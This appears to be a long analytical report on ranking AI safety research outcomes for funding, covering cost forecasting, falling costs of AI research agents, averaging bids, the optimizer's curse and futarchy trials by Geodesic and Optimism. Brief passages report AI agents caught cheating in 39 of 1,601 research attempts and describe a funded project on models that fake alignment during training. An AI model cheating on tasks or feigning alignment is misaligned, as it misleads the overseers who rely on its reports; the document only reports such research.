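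The organisers could also fund a few outcomes chosen at random, so that any forecast might be tested. Economists have also proposed this for conditional markets. If the list had 40 outcomes with an average cost of $7.5 million, funding four by lottery would cost about $30 million, or 1% of a $3 billion budget. The organisers could give cheaper outcomes a higher chance of selection, provided they adjusted the scores to compensate. If C had a 20% chance and B had 5%, they would count the loss on B four times as heavily as the loss on C.

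Some of the money in a lottery would go to outcomes that are poor value, and the organisers would have to exclude any that might do harm. Four results would also provide little evidence about who forecasts well. If a $20 million attempt at B failed, the organisers would learn that $20 million was not enough for that team, but not how much would have been enough.

An expert panel would be cheaper and could cover all 40 outcomes. But if the organisers scored forecasters against the panel's estimates, they would reward forecasters for copying its mistakes. A panel would be more useful combined with the lottery. If the four selected outcomes cost 50% more than the panel expected, the organisers would have some reason to raise its other estimates. They could use bids for work that a team can promise to deliver and the panel for everything else.

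### Overruns and reference classes

People tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take and how much they will cost, even when they know that similar plans ran over. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, their average estimate was 49 days.

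The largest collections of data on cost overruns come from construction. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites average overruns, adjusted for inflation, of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. England's national roads company did much better, with a typical overrun of only 2.4% on the 138 major schemes it completed between 2001 and 2016. Sincere optimism causes some overruns, but promoters may also give low estimates on purpose to get a project approved.

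Reference-class forecasting tries to correct the bias by starting from the results of similar projects. The forecaster collects completed projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and assumes that the new project will follow the same distribution unless there is good reason to expect otherwise. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). For roads, the government used 172 completed projects, of which 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would therefore add 32% to the estimate.

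The required budget depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If a team estimates that Outcome A will cost $2 million, the road data imply that the team needs $2.64 million for an 80% chance of success, while the dam data imply $4 million.

For Outcome A, the cancer project is a closer match than roads or dams. Errington and colleagues put the final cost at about $53,000 per experiment, and they had selected an average of 3.6 experiments per paper. At that rate, 20 papers would cost about $3.8 million, nearly twice the invented figure. Interpretability research should be cheaper to reproduce, because it needs no mice or cell cultures, and researchers can often share code and models online. But some of the difficulties would be similar. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers, who were unhelpful or did not reply for 32% of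 them.

The project also shows how much a cost forecast depends on what counts as finished. The process took an average of 197 weeks, which is longer than the whole 2026–2028 budget period. The team published approved plans for 29 papers, and *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the 11 whose planned work was never finished, including four that produced no experimental results. If Outcome A requires results for all 20 named papers, one unhelpful research group could prevent it, however much is spent. Requiring 16 of 20 would make the cost much easier to predict.

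Nothing so similar exists for Outcome B. Fusion power has the same problem because nobody has built a fleet of fusion plants. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) explains that Britain's STEP programme uses a mixture of fission plants, large scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport projects for comparison. But *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that the method doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. Forecasters could assemble a mixture for B from past AI contests and searches for new methods in other sciences, but they should treat the resulting distribution as a rough starting point.

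They should probably also expect B's overrun to be large, because B consists almost entirely of an unsolved technical problem. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* discusses the Sydney Opera House, where builders started with unsolved technical problems and a partly specified design, and then had to redo much of the work by trial and error.

Bidders who know that the organisers will correct for optimism may change their bids. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the example of contractors who understate costs by 20% because they expect a 25% increase. A contractor with an honest estimate of $100 would bid $80, which the increase would bring back to $100. Any optimism in the honest estimate would then remain uncorrected. Organisers could avoid this by making the winning team deliver at the price it bid, at least for outcomes like A.

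### Predicting which research will work

If each try at B costs $2 million, the expected cost of achieving B is $10 million at a 20% success rate, $20 million at 10% and $40 million at 5%. Forecasting B's cost therefore requires judging how promising the available ideas are.

Experts did badly at a simple version of this task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers compared pairs of published ideas in language-model research and predicted which had performed better on a set of tests. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Using only the predictions of the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised accuracy to only 60%.

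Wen, Si and colleagues trained an AI model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It did better than the researchers, with 64.4% correct on the same 45 pairs, but it led by only seven answers, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. The researchers might also have done better with more than nine minutes. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that experts can quickly tell which experiments will work.

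Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on the same kind of task. It chose the right idea in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The main results did not include a human comparison.

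The trained models did worse on unfamiliar material. The best version by Mule and colleagues scored 67.5% on pairs from the 2025 study and 49.1% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. GPT-5 scored 46% on the pairs from other fields. A model trained on past results may therefore help choose among variations on known methods, but B could require something unlike the ideas in the model's training data. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither covered what the research would cost.

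On general questions about world events, AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. A combined forecast from all 274 bots did much worse than one from the best ten, so organisers should choose a few forecasters with good records rather than a large crowd.

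Bots may be particularly good at numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of cost. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the bots trailed on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 points on numerical ones. There were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus cautions against giving the result much weight.

The questions in such contests usually settle within months. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in *Not So Fast*. The firm objects that short-term questions limit what the Metaculus comparisons can show. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection applies to research costs, which may take years to become known. Organisers could use both human and AI forecasters, since AI forecasts are cheap enough to repeat whenever prices change.

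### Falling costs and the harm of delay

A cost forecast from early 2026 could already be badly out of date. In April, Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* described a test on training a strong AI model with supervision from only a weaker one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weakly supervised model and one with ideal training in seven days. AI agents then closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour would cost $16,800, so the agents made about four times as much progress for a similar amount of money.

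The $150 rate comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), for which 28 experienced researchers were paid to propose ways of reducing faults such as deception in small AI models. AI agents worked on the same faults for about $4 an hour each. On all seven faults that the humans tackled, the agents found a better method, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

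Anthropic put the cost of its agents at $22 an hour in April, and the figure was $4 by August. The April figure includes the cost of training models, but the August figure covers only the agents' own use of AI, so the drop doesn't show that prices fell by 80%. This is another reason to settle on a definition of cost before comparing forecasts.

The agents had clear targets in both studies. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and they found that improving a model on a single test did not improve it in general. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, so monitoring adds to the cost. Much of the work for Outcome A is well specified, so it might become cheaper. Searching for a method for Outcome B might also become cheaper, because a team could build practice trials with known answers. Cheaper AI labour would do little to persuade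 three companies to adopt Outcome C.

Cheaper labour leaves other costs in place. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that an AI agent carried out over about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that time went on training models or waiting for computers, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a week. A person also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems during active periods.

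Testing can become the main expense once ideas are cheap. In *rTaste* (2026), the cost of having an AI model propose small experiments varied about a hundredfold between models. The cost of running the experiments varied only twofold, partly because the same two AI systems ran them all. Auditors judged 18% of the experiments from one of these systems unsound, compared with 3% from the other. For Outcome A, a cheap attempt to reproduce a paper is worth little if an expert then has to repeat it. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents based on older models tried to rediscover published findings for about $2 to $13, but even the better ones scored below 50 out of 100.

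Suppose that $1.5 million of Outcome A's $2 million cost pays for work whose price halves every year, and the other $500,000 pays for things that don't get cheaper. Waiting a year cuts the cost to $1.25 million. If A is still worth $6 million, its value per dollar rises from $3 to $4.80.

| Start | Work that gets cheaper | Other costs | Total | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | 3 |
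| In one year | $0.75 million | $0.5 million | $1.25 million | 4.8 |
| In two years | $0.375 million | $0.5 million | $0.875 million | 6.9 |

Outcome C returns 6 per dollar, and most of its cost would be negotiation, so its price might not fall at all. Outcome A would then overtake C within two years, with no change in how anyone values either outcome.

But A might be worth less than $6 million by then. Reproducing 20 papers helps most before other researchers and companies rely on them, and it won't help at all if a catastrophe comes first. Waiting a year saves $750,000, or 12.5% of A's value, so the funder should wait only if the chance that the delay would make A useless is below 12.5%. The average loss from waiting is $1.2 million if that chance is 20%, and $300,000 if it is 5%.

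The calculation also depends on how else the funder could use the money. If the funder's next-best project returns $2 of value per dollar, the $750,000 saved is worth $1.5 million, so waiting makes sense unless it would reduce A's value by more than 25%. A second year of waiting saves only another $375,000, so the case for waiting weakens quickly.

A funder could pay someone to collect code, data and missing details for the 20 papers now, and leave the reproductions until agents can do them more cheaply. Collecting this material is part of A and may become harder with time, since Errington and colleagues found that requests for data often fail because the original researchers have long since moved on. So that funders can make such decisions, forecasters should give a cost for each of several start dates and estimate hours of expert work, AI use and computing separately. The organisers could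 then update the list when prices change without asking for new forecasts.

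## Combining values and costs into a ranking

The bids and cost forecasts give the organisers dozens of values and a range of costs for each outcome, which they must combine into a single number to rank the outcomes. Several reasonable ways of doing this produce different rankings.

In this invented example, three attendees bid on A, B and C. The bids for A and C come from the VCG example, but the bids for B and all the costs are new. All figures are in millions of dollars. Each bid is the value an attendee places on an outcome, not the amount of the budget they would set aside for it, because bidding budget amounts would count cost twice.

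| Outcome | Bids | Expected cost | Mean bid ÷ cost | Median bid ÷ cost | Geometric mean ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2, 10, 60 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| C | 8, 9, 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.04 |

A comes first by every method. B comes second if the organisers use the mean, but with the median it comes last and doesn't seem worth its cost.

### Choosing an average

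B ranks second because of the third attendee's bid. B would fall behind C if that bid were below $42 million and would overtake A if it were above $78 million.

As in the budget example, using the median would protect the list against exaggeration, but it would also ignore a minority who may be right. If the organisers think the three bids for B are equally likely to be correct, B's expected value is $24 million, and a funder who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean.

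The geometric mean suits cases where people are wrong by multiples. If an outcome is worth $10 million, and one person bids half that and another bids double, the ordinary mean is $12.5 million and the geometric mean is $10 million. But a single bid of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so any attendee could veto any outcome, and it doesn't work with negative bids, as Sempere found.

The organisers could sort outcomes by the mean and mark each one whose rank would change a lot if they sorted by the median instead. Readers would then know to look for the few people behind a high score and read their arguments.

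### Adding or averaging

The organisers should add the bids if each attendee states a personal benefit, because the group gets all of those benefits, but average them if the attendees are all estimating the same benefit. If three surveyors each value a house at $400,000, the best estimate of its value is $400,000, not $1.2 million. Pomeranz's attendees would all be judging what an outcome is worth to the same funder, so the organisers should average their bids.

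Adding the attendees' values instead of averaging them gives A, B and C scores of 7.5, 6 and 4.5. These are three times the scores from the mean, so the order stays the same. But adding can change which outcomes pass the threshold for "worth funding", which is a score of 1. If C cost $10 million, it would score 1.8 by adding and 0.6 by averaging. With 50 attendees, adding would make every outcome look 50 times as good as it should, and almost all of them would pass.

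Totals and averages give the same order only if everyone bids on everything. If the second attendee has a conflict of interest and doesn't bid on A, A's total falls from 15 to 9 and its score from 7.5 to 4.5, level with C and behind B. A's average falls only from 5 to 4.5, which keeps it in first place.

### Dividing by an uncertain cost

B's actual cost could be far from its expected cost of $12 million. If B is equally likely to cost $2 million or $22 million, its value per dollar is either 12 or about 1.1. The average of those two ratios is about 6.5, which would put B far ahead of A. But dividing the average value by the average cost still gives 2.

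A funder who promises to pay for B whatever it costs should use the ratio of 2. If the funder promised this for ten similar outcomes, it would spend about $120 million and get about $240 million of value. The ratio of 6.5 is misleading because it gives the cheap and expensive cases equal weight, although the expensive case uses 11 times as much money.

Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) reached the same conclusion for medical spending in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, finding that averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. B shows the inconsistency, because its average value per dollar of cost is 6.5, but its average cost per dollar of value is 50 cents, which implies a return of 2. Averaging ratios can also make a programme look much less cost-effective than it is. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*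 gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Over many such programmes, each life saved would cost about $100, but averaging the three possible costs per life gives about $3,400.

Averaging ratios can also make a harmful project look good. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of costing $1 million and doing $20 million of good, and a 90% chance of costing $100 million and doing $3 million of harm. Its average ratio is almost 2, about the same as B's score, but on average it does $0.7 million of harm before counting the cost.

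The average ratio is correct when someone spends a fixed sum on as many units as possible. A commenter on *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* compares two malaria charities. One buys bednets for $1 each, and the other will pay either $0.50 or $1.50 per net, with equal odds. A donation of $100 buys 100 nets from the first and an average of 133 from the second. But a donor who wanted exactly 100 nets would pay an average of $100 at either charity.

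*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* originally recommended the ratio of averages, but its author changed position after commenters pointed out that donors usually give fixed amounts. In the revised example, the cost of saving a life is equally likely to be $10, $1,000 or $1,990. If one unknown price applies to every life, $6,000 saves about 203 lives on average. If the donor instead funds separate projects that each save one life at their own price, $6,000 saves about six. Research outcomes are like the separate projects, because a funder can't buy the same outcome repeatedly if it turns out to be cheap.

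A funder can still benefit from B's uncertain cost by setting a limit. Spending $2 million gives a 50% chance of an outcome worth $24 million, or $6 of value per dollar. If that fails, finishing B would take another $20 million and return only $1.20 per dollar, so the funder would do better to pay for A and C. The right calculation depends on what the funder is deciding:

| Decision | Calculation | Result for B |
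|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever B costs | Average value ÷ average cost | 2 |
| Spend up to $2 million, then stop | Chance of success × value ÷ amount spent | 6 |
| Spend a fixed sum on many units at one unknown price | Average of value ÷ cost | Does not apply |

The organisers could therefore list "the first $2 million of work on B" as a separate item, using the forecasters' estimates of B's chance of success at different budgets.

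Health economists often calculate a net benefit instead of a ratio. As *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains, they multiply a treatment's effect by the most they would pay for each unit of it, then subtract the cost. They also plot the chance that a treatment is cost-effective at different thresholds. B has a 100% chance of returning at least $1 of value per dollar, but only a 50% chance of returning at least $2.

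### Spending a fixed budget

A funder can't decide what to buy from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. A funder with $12 million who goes down the list would buy A for $2 million, find that the remaining $10 million doesn't cover B, and buy C for $4 million. A and C are worth $11 million together, whereas B alone would have used the whole budget and been worth $24 million.

However, funding A and C leaves $6 million unspent, so the comparison depends on how else the funder could use that money. If it could produce more than $13 million of value elsewhere, or about $2.20 per dollar, A and C would still be the better choice. The funder could also find a partner to pay the extra $2 million needed to fund both A and B, which are worth $29 million together.

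Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Going down the list works well when each outcome costs little compared with the budget. If no outcome costs more than 1% of the budget and the outcomes don't affect one another, a funder who stops at the first one that exceeds the remaining money will get at least 99% of the highest possible value. For a $3 billion budget, the 1% limit is $30 million. Smaller funders should have a computer search for the best combination.

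### Outcomes that affect one another

The first part of the work on some outcomes provides most of the value. If the 10 most important papers in Outcome A provide $4 million of its $5 million value for half the cost, they return $4 of value per dollar spent, and the other 10 return $1. The organisers should list the two halves separately, and the second half would rank below C. Similarly, a second method for finding hidden objectives would add much less than the first, so a funder shouldn't pay the full value for both.

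Work on one outcome can also lower the cost of another. The team that reproduces 20 interpretability papers might build tools that cut the cost of B from $12 million to $9 million. A and B would then cost $11 million together, and the funder with $12 million could buy both. With the $3 million saved on B included, A would return $4 per dollar instead of $2.50.

Other outcomes are worth little alone. Suppose B is worth only $4 million unless AI companies agree to use the method. Getting this agreement would cost $3 million, and it would be worth nothing without a method. Scored separately, B would get 0.33 and the agreement 0, putting both at the bottom of the list. As a package, they would cost $15 million, be worth $24 million, and score 1.6, higher than C.

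A list of 40 outcomes has 780 possible pairs, too many for attendees to value. The organisers could ask attendees to name the pairs whose outcomes they think affect each other most, and collect bids for only those pairs.

### Outcomes that some people think are harmful

If a fourth attendee thinks B would do $40 million of harm, its average value falls from $24 million to $8 million, and its score falls to 0.67. The average is still the best single estimate if all four people are equally likely to be right. But it could suggest to readers that everyone thinks B is slightly useful, when they disagree about whether it is very good or very bad. The list should show how many bids were negative, and a funder should try to find out who is right before paying for B.

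Rewording an outcome would sometimes satisfy the people who object to it. The final version of Outcome B requires the organisers to publish the test models and the answers, which AI companies could use to train models to pass the test. A reply in bpomo's thread suggests ways to make this harder, including not sharing tests with the companies and running them only after a model is in use. Someone who would pay to prevent B as written might pay for a version that keeps the test models and answers private.

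Outcomes with a negative average value shouldn't be in the ranking. An outcome that does $10 million of harm scores −5 if it costs $2 million and −0.5 if it costs $20 million, so the ratio makes the same harm look better when it costs more. The organisers could list these outcomes separately and ask forecasters what it would cost to prevent them.

### The optimizer's curse

The top-ranked outcomes will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved this and named the effect.

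The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The estimate for the best option is correct on average, and no option is worth more than the best one. So, on average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to.

Choosing outcomes for their low cost forecasts has the same effect, which is why the chosen ones tend to cost more than forecast.

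In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ. If each of the three options is one standard deviation better than the next, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error. The original paper reported an average disappointment of only 0.22, rather than 0.54, for gaps of one standard deviation.

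*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. But noisier estimates are more likely to be very high by luck. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. All had the same range of true effects, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. One of these noisy charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A funder who ignored the noisy charities would have saved almost twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

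On a list of research outcomes, this would favour speculative ones like B over routine ones like A.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value of a typical option, and to pull the noisy ones further:

> adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × typical value
>
> w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, w was 0.8 for the ordinary charities and 0.2 for the noisy ones. A noisy charity therefore needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally with an ordinary one. In comparisons between the best-looking charity of each kind, this adjustment raised the share of correct choices from about 30% to about 75%.

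The same formula changes the order of the three outcomes. Suppose a typical outcome returns $1 per dollar and true returns have a standard deviation of 1. The organisers can estimate the errors from the spread of the bids, by dividing the standard deviation of the three scores by the square root of 3.

| Outcome | Score | Spread of errors | Weight (w) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
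| C | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.3 |

B loses most of its lead over a typical outcome and falls just behind C. But if true returns have a standard deviation of 3, B's adjusted score is 1.8, still ahead of C's 1.5. The order depends on how much true outcomes differ, which nobody can observe. The researchers in Sempere's first study thought the best work was millions of times as valuable as the worst. A range that wide would call for little shrinking, but some of it was error. Disagreement between bidders also doesn't reveal mistakes they all share.

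Companies that run many experiments are in a better position than a conference, which would start with no record of past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Meta, which tests changes to its products and launches the ones that seem to work. The method uses the company's data to estimate how much effects normally vary, and adjusts how much it shrinks each experiment's estimated effect.

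Charity evaluators have mostly relied on judgement. According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't formally correct for the curse, partly because the necessary figures are hard to estimate. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal warns against applying the formula on top of an adjustment like this, since both correct for some of the same luck.

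Opinions differ about how much the curse matters for large funders. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Alexander Berger called it an issue for Coefficient too, and one of many reasons to divide money among different views of what matters most. Another commenter thought it was a minor problem, because causes differ so much in value that errors rarely change which one looks best. That may be true of whole causes, but the outcomes on one list would probably be closer in value.

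The organisers could also have a second group revalue the ten highest-valued outcomes without seeing the original bids. The new estimates would not have the same bias, because the luck that helped put outcomes on the shortlist would not affect the second round. If the organisers then used the new estimates to pick the best of the ten, a smaller version of the curse would return. How much to correct the estimates also depends on their purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating the value of a chosen option can differ from the best method for choosing it.

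### Showing uncertain ranks

Numbering the outcomes from 1 to 40 would make the list look more precise than it is. Research funders have the same problem with grant applications. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

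A simulation can show how uncertain each rank is. For the three outcomes, it could draw one bid at random for each, divide it by the expected cost and record the order. There are only 27 possible combinations, which give these chances when ties count half for each place:

| Outcome | Rank by mean | Chance of 1st | Chance of 2nd | Chance of 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 56% | 39% | 6% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 11% | 56% |
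| C | 3 | 11% | 50% | 39% |

B ranks second by the mean, but that is its least likely rank. It is probably either the best buy or the worst, depending on whether the third attendee is right.

To rank a full list of outcomes, the simulation should sample attendees at random, keeping each person's opinions together. In each round, it would make 50 random picks from the 50 attendees, allowing repeats, then draw a cost for each outcome from the forecasts and rank the outcomes by average value per dollar. After 10,000 rounds, the organisers could report how often each outcome ranked in the top five. This would show how much the list depends on who attended, but not whether the attendees share a mistake.

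The published list could then include a line such as "Outcome A: $2.40 of value per dollar, 85% chance of being in the top five, probably between 1st and 6th". The organisers should sort by the adjusted score and show the chance beside it. Sorting by the chance itself would favour noisy outcomes again, as B's 33% chance of coming first shows. They could also mark every outcome that might belong in the top five. *csranks* (2024), a software package for uncertain rankings, produces such a set at a chosen confidence level, usually with more than five items.

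Heyard and colleagues use a similar method to decide which Swiss proposals to fund. Their model corrects for assessors who give high or low scores to everything, then estimates an average rank and a range for each proposal. Proposals whose range includes the cut-off go into a lottery. In one group of 14 medical proposals with money for seven, the method would fund five, reject five and choose two of the other four at random. In simulations with 50 proposals and 10 assessors, the simplest version of the model reduced the typical error in a proposal's rank from about 2.1 places to 1.9. This gain is small, so the main benefit is showing which differences between proposals are too small to trust.

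The lottery is more controversial. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, proved that a funder who trusts a complete statistical model never needs a lottery, because some fixed choice does at least as well on average. They think lotteries make sense when a funder has only a rough range for each proposal and wants to limit the damage if the true order is the worst one those ranges allow. They also criticise the more common practice of drawing at random from all proposals above a minimum standard, because it can fund a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one.

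A lottery would also let AI safety funders test the cost forecasts by funding a few outcomes at random. Drawing these from near-ties around the cut-off would sacrifice little expected value, but it would not test the forecasts for outcomes far down the list. Funders would still need to give some of those a small chance of being funded.

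## Conditional prediction markets that choose projects

In Pomeranz's procedure, one group provides values, another provides costs, and the organisers combine them. Futarchy, which uses market predictions to choose projects, would replace much of this with betting. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. In 2025 an AI safety startup used them to choose research projects, and two cryptocurrency organisations used them to award grants.

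### From prices to a decision

A funder using futarchy would take five steps:

1. Choose a measure of success that anyone can check later.
2. Open a market for each project, in contracts that pay out according to that measure.
3. At a fixed time, fund the project with the highest price.
4. Cancel every trade on the other projects and return the traders' money.
5. Once the result is known, pay the people who hold contracts on the funded project.

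Suppose a funder has $2 million for either Outcome A or Outcome B, and each contract pays $1 if the funded team succeeds by the end of 2028. Contracts trade at 70 cents for A and 7 cents for B. A trader who thinks B has a 20% chance of success buys 100 contracts on it for $7. If the funder pays for A, the trader gets the $7 back. If new evidence convinces other traders and B's price overtakes A's, the funder pays for B, and the trader gets $100 if the team succeeds and nothing if it fails.

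At the original prices, the funder chooses A only because A is more likely to succeed. If B is worth more than ten times as much as A, B is the better choice even with a 7% chance of success. In Hanson's version of futarchy, people vote on what they want and markets predict how to get it, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the prediction-market site Manifold. Futarchy could therefore do the forecasters' job, but the funder would still need the attendees' bids or a single measure of success that suits every project.

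### Nine proposals for a training programme

Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used the same measures for every project. It had agreed to mentor teams in MARS, an alignment research training programme in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* lists nine proposals in groups of three, two and four, each group with its own mentors. Anyone could trade on the proposals on Manifold, which uses play money, for about two weeks in October 2025. Geodesic would then run the project with the highest forecast in each group. It believed this was the first public use of futarchy to choose research projects.

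Traders forecast five results for each proposal. The dates below follow from the programme's start on 1 December 2025.

| Question | Latest date for an answer |
|---|---|
| Will the team publish a LessWrong post that gets 50 upvotes within a month? | July 2026 |
| If so, will the post get 150? | July 2026 |
| Will the team put a paper online? | September 2026 |
| If so, will one of three top machine-learning conferences accept it within six months? | March 2027 |
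| If there is a paper, will it get 10 citations within a year? | September 2027 |

Geodesic planned to average the five forecasts, which can favour the wrong project because three of them apply only if an earlier result happens. Suppose Project X has a 20% chance of producing a paper, and a paper from it would have an 80% chance of acceptance and an 80% chance of 10 citations. For Project Y, the figures are 60%, 40% and 40%. X's average is 60% and Y's is 47%, but X has only a 16% chance of producing an accepted paper, while Y has a 24% chance. Multiplying each conditional forecast by the chance of its condition would fix this.

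One commenter asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, a safeguard that critics of futarchy recommend. Geodesic declined, arguing that the usual distortions shouldn't arise because the options were similar in kind, the market would make the decision, and the mentors were trading too. Another commenter raised Goodhart's law. Geodesic replied that judging a few ideas on several measures left little room for gaming, but that wide use of forum votes as a measure could harm the forum.

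JasonB, who organised the trial, later announced the winners. The first, Goal Crystallisation, was about whether a model that only pretends to be aligned during training keeps its original goals. The second was about whether language models can monitor their own internal predictions, and the third about whether models can resist applying what they learn in training to tasks that humans oversee less well. The announcement gave no prices or trading totals, and there is no known public tally of how the markets settled. The deadlines for the first three questions have passed, but a paper that appeared in the summer of 2026 could still be waiting for a conference decision or its tenth citation.

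According to *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, the Goal Crystallisation team got no positive result and had to shut the project down. We can learn little about the market from one failure, since a project with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten, and nobody ran the two proposals that Goal Crystallisation beat. But the failure does show a gap in the measures of success. They didn't require the LessWrong post to report a positive result, so a popular enough account of what went wrong could have counted as a success.

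### Optimism's market and its council

Optimism, a cryptocurrency organisation whose members help govern a group of linked blockchains, had run a larger trial that spring. A play-money market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same 22. Each chosen project would get 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. Optimism wanted the grants to increase the money users had deposited in the projects' software, and it measured the change over 84 days.

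Anyone could sign up to forecast. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives these top fives:

| Rank | Market's choice | Forecast growth in deposits | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | Rocket Pool |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | SuperForm |
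| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Reservoir |

The lists share two projects. Two random sets of five from 22 would share 1.1 on average, so this is only slight evidence that the traders and the council saw the same merits.

Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. One more point from the council would have erased most of the market's lead. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but it also picked the one that did worst. Rocket Pool's measured deposits stayed at zero, although both the market and the council had ranked it near the top, apparently because people confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of its token elsewhere.

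The forecasts were far too high. They put the total gain for the five projects the market chose at about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million. *Optimism* suggests several reasons. Forecasters lost nothing of real value by exaggerating, some may have been trying to win a grant for a project they favoured, and every market opened at $50 million, which may have anchored the trading. Overestimating every project by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, but the project with the highest forecast gained nothing.

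Council members objected to the comparison. One replied to the findings that the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, when its strength lies in examining how each applicant would spend a grant. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process. The member also suggested comparing the market with a random selection, which would have been useful. Another complaint, in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, was that most of the growth came from changes in cryptocurrency prices. Deposits in Balancer & Beets had fallen when measured in ether instead of dollars.

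A funder most needs to know how much of the growth the grants caused, and even a fair comparison would not have shown that. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth got a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* used this cutoff to compare funded projects with unfunded ones. The funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The market may still have picked projects that were going to grow anyway.

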